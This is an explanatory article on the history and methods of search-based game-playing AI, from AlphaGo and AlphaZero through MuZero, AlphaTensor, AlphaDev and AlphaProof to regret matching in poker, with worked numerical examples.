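In October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion. It won all five formal games, which both sides had agreed beforehand would be the only ones to count. They also played five informal games with only 30 seconds per move, and Fan Hui won two of them. AlphaGo was clearly the better player, but losing two games out of ten to a 2-dan professional left doubt about how it would do against the best players in the world.

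Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles, and in *8 years later* he recalls expecting an easy victory over AlphaGo. By the time they played in Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo's networks were larger and had trained for longer. The value network had also learned from fast games that AlphaGo played with its search switched on, so it was predicting the results of stronger play. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

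On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who led the project, says in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Some viewers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later lost the game.

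The DeepMind engineers put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, explains that this figure came from the network trained on human games, which also supplies the priors. AlphaGo therefore chose a move with a very low prior. The PUCT rule allows this because the bonus of an untried move, c · P · √ΣN, grows with the number of simulations. With c = 5 and a prior of 0.0001, it is 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. The search will eventually try such a move, and if the positions that follow look good, the move's average value will lead the search to keep exploring it.

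Lee said after seeing the move that AlphaGo was surely creative, and Silver says the same. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, sides more with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". These views don't seem to conflict much, because AlphaGo's parts were standard and the move was still new to Go players, who have since adopted it.

Lee won the fourth game with a surprise move of his own, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones at move 78. According to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), the team spent the next day looking for a bug and found none. In January 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, and that year AlphaGo won a match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

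### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo used search mainly to play, but AlphaGo Zero also used it to learn, which let the team drop the human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program with a single network that returns both the move probabilities p and the value v. The network takes as input the most recent board positions and whose turn it is. The search uses no playouts, so v alone scores each new position.

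The network starts with random weights and then repeats this loop:

1. Self-play: the program plays 25,000 games against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It turns the visit counts into probabilities π and picks its move from them.
2. Recording: when a game ends, the program scores it by the rules. For every position s it stores π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
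3. Training: the program draws positions at random from the last 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
4. Checking: after every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the self-play.

Step 1 converts visits to probabilities using π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / ΣN^(1/τ). For the first 30 moves, τ is 1 and each move's probability is its share of the visits, which gives varied openings. After that, τ is close to 0 and the program plays the most visited move. The program also mixes random noise into the priors of the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that a move to which the network gives a low prior may still get a few simulations.

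Step 3 minimizes the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted v = 0.5, the term is 0.25 if the player won and 2.25 if the player lost. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too large, and its c is a separate constant, set at 0.0001.

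### One step of the search

Suppose the search is at a position with three legal moves and 16 visits so far, and c in the PUCT rule is 1. The square root of 16 is 4.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.218 | 0.718 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.200 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.200 | 0.650 |

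The search chooses B and follows the tree below it to a new position, which the network values at 0.31 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B now has 6 visits, and its mean falls to (5 × 0.55 + 0.31)/6 = 0.51. With 17 visits in total, the scores become 0.725 for A, 0.687 for B and 0.656 for C, so the next simulation goes to A.

If the search stopped before that simulation, the visit counts would be 10, 6 and 1. With τ = 1, the training target is π = (10/17, 6/17, 1/17), about 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. The network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so training would make B a little more likely in positions like this one and C a little less. The term −π·log p is 0.861 for the old probabilities and reaches its minimum, 0.846, when p equals π. A real search has a hundred times as many simulations and can move the probabilities much further.

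### Why search improves the policy

The visit counts are useful as a target because they depart from the priors when looking ahead reveals differences in value between moves. If every move has the same average value, the search evens out the bonuses, which makes 1 + N proportional to P, and the visit shares end up close to the priors. In the example, B gained because the positions after it had looked better than those after A. The target is thus the network's priors corrected by look-ahead, and moves chosen from the corrected probabilities are usually much stronger.

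Silver and colleagues relate AlphaGo Zero's training to policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and using those estimates to find a better one. In AlphaGo Zero, the search finds the better policy. The program also uses the search in its self-play games, so the results estimate that policy's value. After training, the network proposes without search roughly what used to take 1,600 simulations to find, and the next 1,600 simulations start from those proposals.

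The search is not guaranteed to improve the policy in any given position. If the value estimates are wrong, it can shift visits to a worse move, and the network will then learn the mistake. Game results correct this in the long run, but only in positions that self-play reaches. With too few simulations, the search barely departs from the priors, so the policy hardly changes.

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber independently arrived at the same idea, which they called Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A tree search acts as the expert, and a neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate it. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's next search. They tested the method on the board game Hex.

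### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was ahead of the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match with Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and its opponent ran on 48.

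That score reflects changes to the network as well as the absence of human games. The new network had a more modern design and shared its layers between policy and value, and each change was worth around 600 Elo points in a separate test. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of identical design on human games. It predicted 54% of professional moves correctly, against 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program beat it within its first 24 hours of training.

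The self-taught program went through some of the stages a human learner does. At three hours it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and which groups of stones can survive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some in favour of its own. It learned surprisingly late to play ladders, long sequences of forced moves that human beginners learn early.

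A second run with a network twice as deep lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The team rated the resulting program in a tournament with 5 seconds per move.

| Program | Elo | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
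| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 | not given |

AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and the playouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a separate match with two hours per side. Their Elo ratings predict a score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero, so the ratings were accurate in this case.

The bottom row shows how much the program still depended on search. Without search, the network plays the move it rates most probable, and its rating falls by 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone played at the level of a strong professional, some 150 points above Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 and almost level with the program that had beaten him using 176 GPUs. It passed the best humans by a wide margin only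 with test-time search, meaning search during play after training has ended.

### AlphaZero and the Stockfish matches

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the loop to chess and shogi as well as Go with few changes. Chess has draws, so the value became the expected result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected Go positions to get extra training data, but AlphaZero did not, because pawns move in only one direction. The team also dropped the 55% test and always used the latest network. All three games used the same settings, except for the amount of exploration noise, which depended on the usual number of legal moves.

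AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game from random weights, using 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games. In tests at one second per move, it passed the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than 2. Training would have taken longer with less hardware. After training, AlphaZero played 100-game matches against each program at one minute per move.

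| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, 25 of AlphaZero's 28 wins against Stockfish came with the white pieces. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, almost 900 times fewer than Stockfish's 70 million.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions, and Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, criticized the time control and settings. Stockfish's developers had tuned it to spend more of its clock on critical moves, which it could not do with a fixed minute per move. Its hash table, which stores positions it has already examined, had only one gigabyte of memory. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish examined about 4 billion in a minute, which left about a quarter of a byte for each. The version was also a year old and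 had no book of prepared openings.

DeepMind answered with a rematch, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with a 32-gigabyte hash table, the settings of a leading computer chess championship. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. The critics were therefore wrong about which program was stronger, but they may have been right about the margin. AlphaZero's results correspond to a lead of 100 Elo points in the first match and about 52 in the rematch, although part of that drop may be because longer games tend to produce more draws.

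### KataGo and the cost of training

Few other groups had enough computing power to reproduce AlphaZero. Its Go run used about 41 TPU-years, and ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction, used about 74 GPU-years. David Wu's program KataGo surpassed ELF using about 1.4 GPU-years, training on at most 28 GPUs over 19 days. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo won 239 to 254 of 400 games in each of three matches against ELF. Like AlphaZero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

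Wu's improvements mostly get more information out of each game. In AlphaZero's method, a game of some 200 moves produces a policy target for every move but only one result for the value to learn from. The value would learn faster from many quick games, and the policy needs long searches, since short ones hardly depart from the priors. KataGo therefore runs a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one of 100 on the rest, and trains only on positions with a full search. The average is 225 simulations per move, so the same computation buys more than two and a half times as many games. (The numbers later rose to 1,000 and 200.)

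KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point and what the final score will be, since the result of a Go game is a sum over the board. If the network lost because it misjudged one corner, the error can then be traced to that corner and not just to the game as a whole.

Wu tested each idea by leaving it out of a shorter training run of about two days and estimating how much longer the program then needed to reach the same strength.

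| Idea | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 65% |
| Letting the network use information from the whole board at once | 60% |
| Go-specific inputs, such as whether a ladder works | 55% |
| Mixing full and quick searches | 37% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 30% |
| Forcing some visits to unlikely moves, then removing them from the target | 25% |

Together, the six gains multiply to make training about 9 times faster, while the measured speedup over ELF is about 50 times. Wu suspects that several of the gains grow in longer runs and that engineering differences explain some of the remaining gap. The four ideas that are not specific to Go account for a factor of about 3.6, and the other two for about 2.6. The factor of 2.6 is a fair measure of the training speed AlphaZero gave up by using no knowledge of the game beyond its rules.

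### Chess and Go engines in 2026

ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) calls AlphaZero the program on which all modern chess engines are based. This is truer of how they evaluate positions than of how they search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, follows AlphaZero closely and uses the same kind of tree search. AlphaZero's results had led its developers to question whether alpha-beta was really the better search for chess. But Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search when it added a small, fast neural network in 2020, and it has won most of the major engine championships since.

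No human competes with these engines on equal terms. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating, 2,882, in 2014, and by 2025 the leading engines were rated above 3,600. Engines are rated on games against each other, so the two scales do not match exactly, but with a gap of 700 points the best human would be expected to score under 2% of the points.

The Go program KataGo is free to download, and professionals study with it. Humans who beat a top program now do so either with a handicap, as in the 2026 series reported in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, or by steering it into positions it is known to misjudge.

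## Planning without known rules and outside board games, from 2019

AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator. Each simulation tries moves that have not yet been played, so the program must be able to determine which position follows each move, which moves are legal there and whether the game has ended. The rules of chess supply all of this, but a program that receives only the screen images of a video game has no such rules. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns its own model of the game and uses it to search. Other DeepMind programs kept exact rules and turned problems in mathematics and programming into games.

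### MuZero's learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide MuZero's network into three functions.

- The representation function takes recent observations, such as the last 8 Go positions or the last 32 screens of an Atari game, and turns them into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
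- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network did for real positions.

MuZero's hidden state only has to lead to good predictions of the policy, the value and the reward, so it does not have to resemble the board or the screen. Many earlier learned models were trained to predict the next image pixel by pixel, which uses capacity on details that don't affect the choice of action.

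To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played and computes the hidden state at the start. It then applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions it took in the game. At each step, training moves the policy towards the search's visit shares and the value towards the final result, as in AlphaZero, and the predicted reward towards the real one. In Atari games, which can last half an hour, the value instead moves towards the rewards of the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that.

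The search is AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search, with hidden states in place of positions. When a simulation leaves the tree, one call to the dynamics function creates the new state, and one call to the prediction function gives its value and the priors for its moves. Atari games award points during play, so the backup also counts predicted rewards, with a discount of 0.997 per step. If a simulation takes two actions with predicted rewards of 0 and 10 and reaches a state with value 50, the first action scores 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50 = 59.7. Because Atari scores have no fixed range, the program rescales these totals to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the current tree.

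MuZero checks whether moves are legal only at the current position. Deeper in the tree, it could consider an illegal move or play on after checkmate. In practice, the network soon stops proposing moves that never occur in its games, and it is trained to treat a finished game as keeping the same value forever. The learned model replaces the simulator only inside the search. MuZero still learns by playing real games, in which another program enforces the rules and reports the result.

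### What MuZero achieved, and what the search contributed

MuZero matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, in chess and shogi. In Go it played slightly better than AlphaZero with a smaller network. The Atari test covered 57 games for a 1970s console. Researchers report results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
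|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| R2D2, no model or search | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER, no model or search | 200 million | 431% | not given |

MuZero beat R2D2, the previous record holder, in 42 of the 57 Atari games. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old games with the latest network, which gives fresh training targets without new play.

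Looking ahead during play helped much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero trained on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and its play kept improving when it was given up to 10 seconds, just as AlphaZero's did with the exact rules. In Atari, scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing straight from the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect the learned model is less accurate for Atari.

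Search mattered more during training. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the team replaced MuZero's training targets with those of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run payoff of each action. The network then learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* similarly found that planning helps most in computing training targets and generating data, based on tests on Atari, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and puzzles. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) then matched MuZero's Atari results without deep search. Their program learns a model as an extra training task but acts directly from its policy network.

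The original MuZero predicts a single next state for each action, so it cannot represent dice rolls. Schrittwieser and colleagues also did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later variants, including Stochastic MuZero, which adds chance events to the tree, and Sampled MuZero, which searches over a random sample of actions when there are too many to consider.

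### Gumbel MuZero and short searches

AlphaZero's search reliably improves the policy only if it has enough simulations. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A position has three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, and the policy plays them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves misses the third and earns 0, so learning from it would make the policy worse.

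Gumbel MuZero instead randomly samples the moves it will try from its policy, without repeats. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability and tries the moves with the highest totals. After estimating their values, it adds to each total a bonus that rises with the move's value, then plays the move with the highest new total.

Without the bonus, the move with the highest total would be an ordinary random draw from the policy, which is a known property of the Gumbel distribution. Another move can overtake it only if that move has a larger bonus, and therefore a higher value. So if the values are correct, the program does at least as well as its policy on average, with any number of simulations. In the example, two draws without repeats include the third move 49% of the time, so with a large enough bonus the program earns an average of 0.49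 instead of 0.2.

With larger simulation budgets, the program eliminates candidate moves in rounds. Given 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations and drops half of the moves after each. Each remaining move gets about 3 simulations in the first round, then 6, 12 and 25. Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. AlphaZero's target gives unvisited moves zero probability, while the new one assumes that they have the position's average value.

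On 9×9 Go, Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2 simulations per move, while MuZero learned nothing useful with 16 or fewer. With 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero on full-size Go and about as well on chess. The main gain is therefore that training takes less computation. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on the same search for tasks with continuous actions, such as how much force a robot applies.

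### EfficientZero and two hours of play

Even the version of MuZero designed to need less data used 200 million frames per game, about 925 hours of play. A harder benchmark limits programs to 400,000 frames on each of 26 Atari games. That is about two hours of play, roughly what the human testers had to get used to each game. MuZero's median score on this benchmark was 23% of the human score. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, which makes three changes to MuZero and raised the median to 109% and the mean to 194%.

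EfficientZero's first change to MuZero gives the model more to learn from. A reward is a single number and is often zero, so MuZero's dynamics function gets little feedback. EfficientZero also trains the dynamics function to predict a next hidden state that matches the one the representation function computes from the real next screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.

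EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over several steps directly. MuZero predicts the reward of each step separately, so its errors add up. When a player in Pong fails to move towards the ball, for example, it is easy to predict that the point will be lost but hard to predict in exactly which frame.

The third change corrects for stale data. EfficientZero has only two hours of play to learn from, so it has to reuse old games played by a weaker policy. It uses fewer real rewards from older games and estimates the rest of the return with a new search using the current network.

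| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 194% | 109% |
| Without matching the next hidden state | 88% | 34% |
| Without predicting total rewards | 148% | 55% |
| Without the correction for old games | 147% | 84% |

The results behind these averages varied widely from game to game. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. It scored 414 points in Breakout against the human's 30, but 97 in Private Eye against almost 70,000.

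According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), the successor EfficientZero V2, which also uses tree search, held the record on this benchmark in 2025. Programs that use neither a model nor search have also become competitive. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged five large networks and reached 96% of the human score over the middle half of their results. A single network scored 84% with about an eighth of the computing.

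### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. His method also works when each entry is a block of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at every level. For large n×n matrices, this cuts the work from about n³ operations to about n^2.81. Applying the method twice takes 49 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices, instead of 64.

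Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such algorithms into a one-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array that records which products of entries belong in which entry of the answer. For 4×4 matrices it has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, 64 of which start at 1 and the rest at 0. Each move is one multiplication. The player picks a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix, a weighted sum from the second, and the weights for adding their product to each entry of the answer. The game then subtracts that product's contribution from the array. When every cell is 0, the moves form a correct algorithm.

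The player loses one point per move. A player that runs out of moves before finishing gets a further penalty, based on how many more moves the remaining array could need. The method with the fewest multiplications therefore scores best.

AlphaTensor plays this game with AlphaZero's combination of network and tree search. Most positions of interest have more than 10¹² possible moves, so the network proposes a sample of them. An array is hard to take apart but easy to build, so the team combined random moves into arrays to get unlimited puzzles with known solutions. They trained the network on these as well as on its own games.

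For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it found more than 14,000 different methods with 49 multiplications, but none with fewer. It improved on other sizes, such as a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, where it reduced the number of multiplications from 80 to 76.

Google DeepMind improved on part of this in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The larger question was how fast the number of operations must grow for very large matrices. Repeating AlphaTensor's 47-step method takes about n^2.78 operations, and theorists already had impractical methods with an exponent near 2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI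 released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof does not determine the smallest number of multiplications for small matrices such as 4×4.

### AlphaDev: sorting routines

Programs that sort long lists usually split them into short ones, so computers constantly run routines for sorting three, four or five numbers. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned writing these routines into a game in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. Each move adds one processor instruction. The reward depends on how well the routine sorts a set of test inputs, and on its length or measured running time.

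AlphaDev, another descendant of AlphaZero, found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, where the best human version took 18. A brute-force check confirmed that no shorter routine exists. AlphaDev's routine for five numbers took 42 instructions instead of 46, and its routine for four matched the human 28. One reduction came from removing a comparison that earlier code repeated needlessly. If an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B.

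The developers of libc++, a standard library for the programming language C++, adopted routines based on these results. The new code was up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000.

The team also tested a conventional method, which makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the improvements. It failed to find the best routines when it started from nothing, but when it started from a good human routine, it matched AlphaDev on lists of fixed length and used less computing. It is therefore unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the fixed-length results. AlphaDev still did better on routines that must handle lists of several lengths, where a shorter program is not always faster. Google DeepMind has since used AlphaEvolve for similar work on code, including a routine used in training its Gemini models.

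### AlphaProof: formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user applies commands called tactics, each of which transforms what remains to be proved, until nothing remains. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game in which each move is a tactic and subtracts one point. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 5 further tactics, the resulting position is worth −5, the value of the longer part.

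AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first learned to predict text from a large body of code and mathematics, then to imitate tactics from human-written Lean proofs. After that it learned by trial and error with a tree search. Unlike chess, mathematics has no single starting position, so the team needed a large supply of problems. A language model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations may have been wrong, but AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

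For each of the hardest problems, the program generated variants and trained on them for days before its final attempt. On two sets of competition problems, increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one TPU raised the share solved by more than 10 percentage points. Training on variants added about 15 percentage points more.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one. Together with a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, it scored at silver-medal level, though AlphaProof's computations took days and contestants have nine hours. A year later, before the AlphaProof paper appeared, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary prose, within the contestants' time limit. By November 2026, AI was proving results far beyond competition level, and Lean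 was still useful for checking them. OpenAI, for example, used it to formalize the 9/4 exponent.

### The need for a reliable and cheap check

In all three games, a computer can score the final result without a human. AlphaTensor's final array is either all zeros or not, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. A mistaken value estimate can therefore waste search time but cannot make a wrong method pass as correct. The check must also take little compute, because the programs learn from so many attempts. According to Ye and colleagues, AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, and a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

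AlphaDev shows how a program can learn when part of the evaluation is slow. Testing whether a short routine sorts correctly is quick, but its running time varies with whatever else the machine is doing, so the team measured each routine they timed many times on several machines. They also trained the network to predict running times, and so had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs AlphaDev generated.

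Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem, and people formalized AlphaProof's test problems by hand. In a market, profits provide a check, but they arrive slowly and depend on what rivals do. A simulated market gives faster feedback, but its results are only as reliable as the simulator.

### Tree search and language models

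A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing an answer resembles making a sequence of moves in a game. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1, a model trained to reason through problems, and reported in January 2025 that the attempt had failed. The team split answers into steps, searched over the steps, and used a second model to estimate the value of partial answers.

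The report gives two reasons why tree search did not scale. The number of possible continuations is far larger than in chess, and when the team limited how many the search could consider, it often got stuck on mediocre answers. It was also hard to train a model to judge individual steps. R1's successful training did not use tree search. The model wrote complete answers to mathematics and programming problems, and automatic checks rewarded the correct ones.

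DeepSeek could therefore check finished answers easily but could not reliably estimate the value of unfinished ones, and tree search needs both. AlphaProof had an advantage because Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after every tactic. Board games also allow both kinds of evaluation. In late 2024, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* described a language model that a Google DeepMind team had trained on chess, Connect Four and Hex. In one version the model guided a tree search, keeping track of the positions itself. In another it wrote out its search as text before choosing a move. Search made the model considerably stronger, and it reached grandmaster level at chess.

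Language models can also write the search program. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, a Gemini model repeatedly edited the C++ code of a tree search, and AlphaEvolve kept versions that played well. The team evolved the general search code separately from game-specific knowledge, such as rules for estimating a position's value, so that an accurate evaluation couldn't make a mediocre search look good.

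They compared the resulting search code with 15 established versions of tree search on more than 400 games, at 50 milliseconds per move. It ranked above AlphaZero's PUCT rule in 62% of 19 games not used in its development, and in 70% of 360 newly generated games. When both used the same trained neural networks, the difference disappeared.

Specialized engines were still far stronger. Against engines at entry-level settings, the evolved programs scored 32% to 41% in Othello, at most 10% in 9×9 Go and at most 7% in chess. At higher settings, the engines won nearly every game. The paper's explanation is that better search makes better use of the knowledge a program has for judging positions but cannot make up for knowledge the program lacks.

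## Why hidden information breaks plain tree search, and what poker programs did instead, from 2007

The tree searches described so far rely on both players seeing the whole position. Each position then has one value, and the program works backwards from those values to the best move. When players have hidden information, the value of a move also depends on how often the player makes it. If a poker player bets only with strong hands, for example, her opponents soon learn to fold when she bets. The programs that beat the best humans at poker instead use counterfactual regret minimization, which researchers later combined with search and neural networks.

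### A game in which looking ahead fails

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, show the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
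| **Scissors** | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The equilibrium policy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against it, rock earns −0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0, paper earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, and scissors earns −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.

Now suppose player 1 chooses first and keeps her choice covered while player 2 chooses. The game is the same, but it now has turns that a program can search. If player 1 looks one move ahead, as a chess program does, she gives each of her moves its value under equilibrium play, which is 0 for all three. The search can't work out the 40/40/20 mix from those values, so it could play rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would win a point per round with paper. A better evaluation function would not help, because the zeros are correct.

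Ordinary minimax search does no better, because it assumes that player 2 sees player 1's move before replying. Rock then loses 1 to paper, paper loses 2 to scissors and scissors loses 2 to rock, so the search always plays rock.

### Guessing the hidden cards

One simple repair, called determinization, is to guess the hidden cards. The program deals them at random in a way that fits what it has seen, searches that deal as if all the cards were face up, and averages the results over many deals. Researchers have used this method in bridge and several other games. Li, Guei and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, describe two faults in it.

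The first is called strategy fusion. Suppose a player can take 60 dollars or play on. If she plays on, she must guess whether a face-down card is red or black, and she wins 100 dollars if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. The search treats the card as face up in every sampled deal, so it always guesses right, values playing on at 100 dollars and turns down the 60. The real player has to make the same guess whatever the card is, so playing on is worth only 50 dollars to her.

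Determinization also does not account for what the opponent knows, a fault called non-locality. In each sampled deal the cards are face up, so the opponent never folds the better hand and a bluff always fails. The program therefore never learns to bluff, however many deals it samples.

### Regret matching

The poker programs solve the problem of finding the right mixture with regret matching, a rule for playing the same game many times. After each round, a player works out how much more each move would have earned than the policy she used. This difference is the move's regret for the round:

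r(a) = u(a, y) − u(x, y)

Here x is her policy, y is the opponent's and u is her expected payoff. She keeps a running total R(a) of the regret for each move. In the next round, she plays each move with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, she plays all moves with equal probability.

If both players use this rule in the scissors variant and start with equal probabilities, their policies always match. Each round is therefore worth 0 on average, and a move's regret is its payoff against the current policy. The numbers below are for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

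| Round | Policy | Payoff of each move | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.67 | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 2 | −1.33, 1, 0.67 |

After round 4, the positive totals are 1 for paper and 0.67 for scissors, so the players next choose paper 60% of the time and scissors 40%. The policy may keep swinging like this, but its average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium of 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors. After four rounds, the average is 0.42 rock, 0.50 paper and 0.08 scissors.

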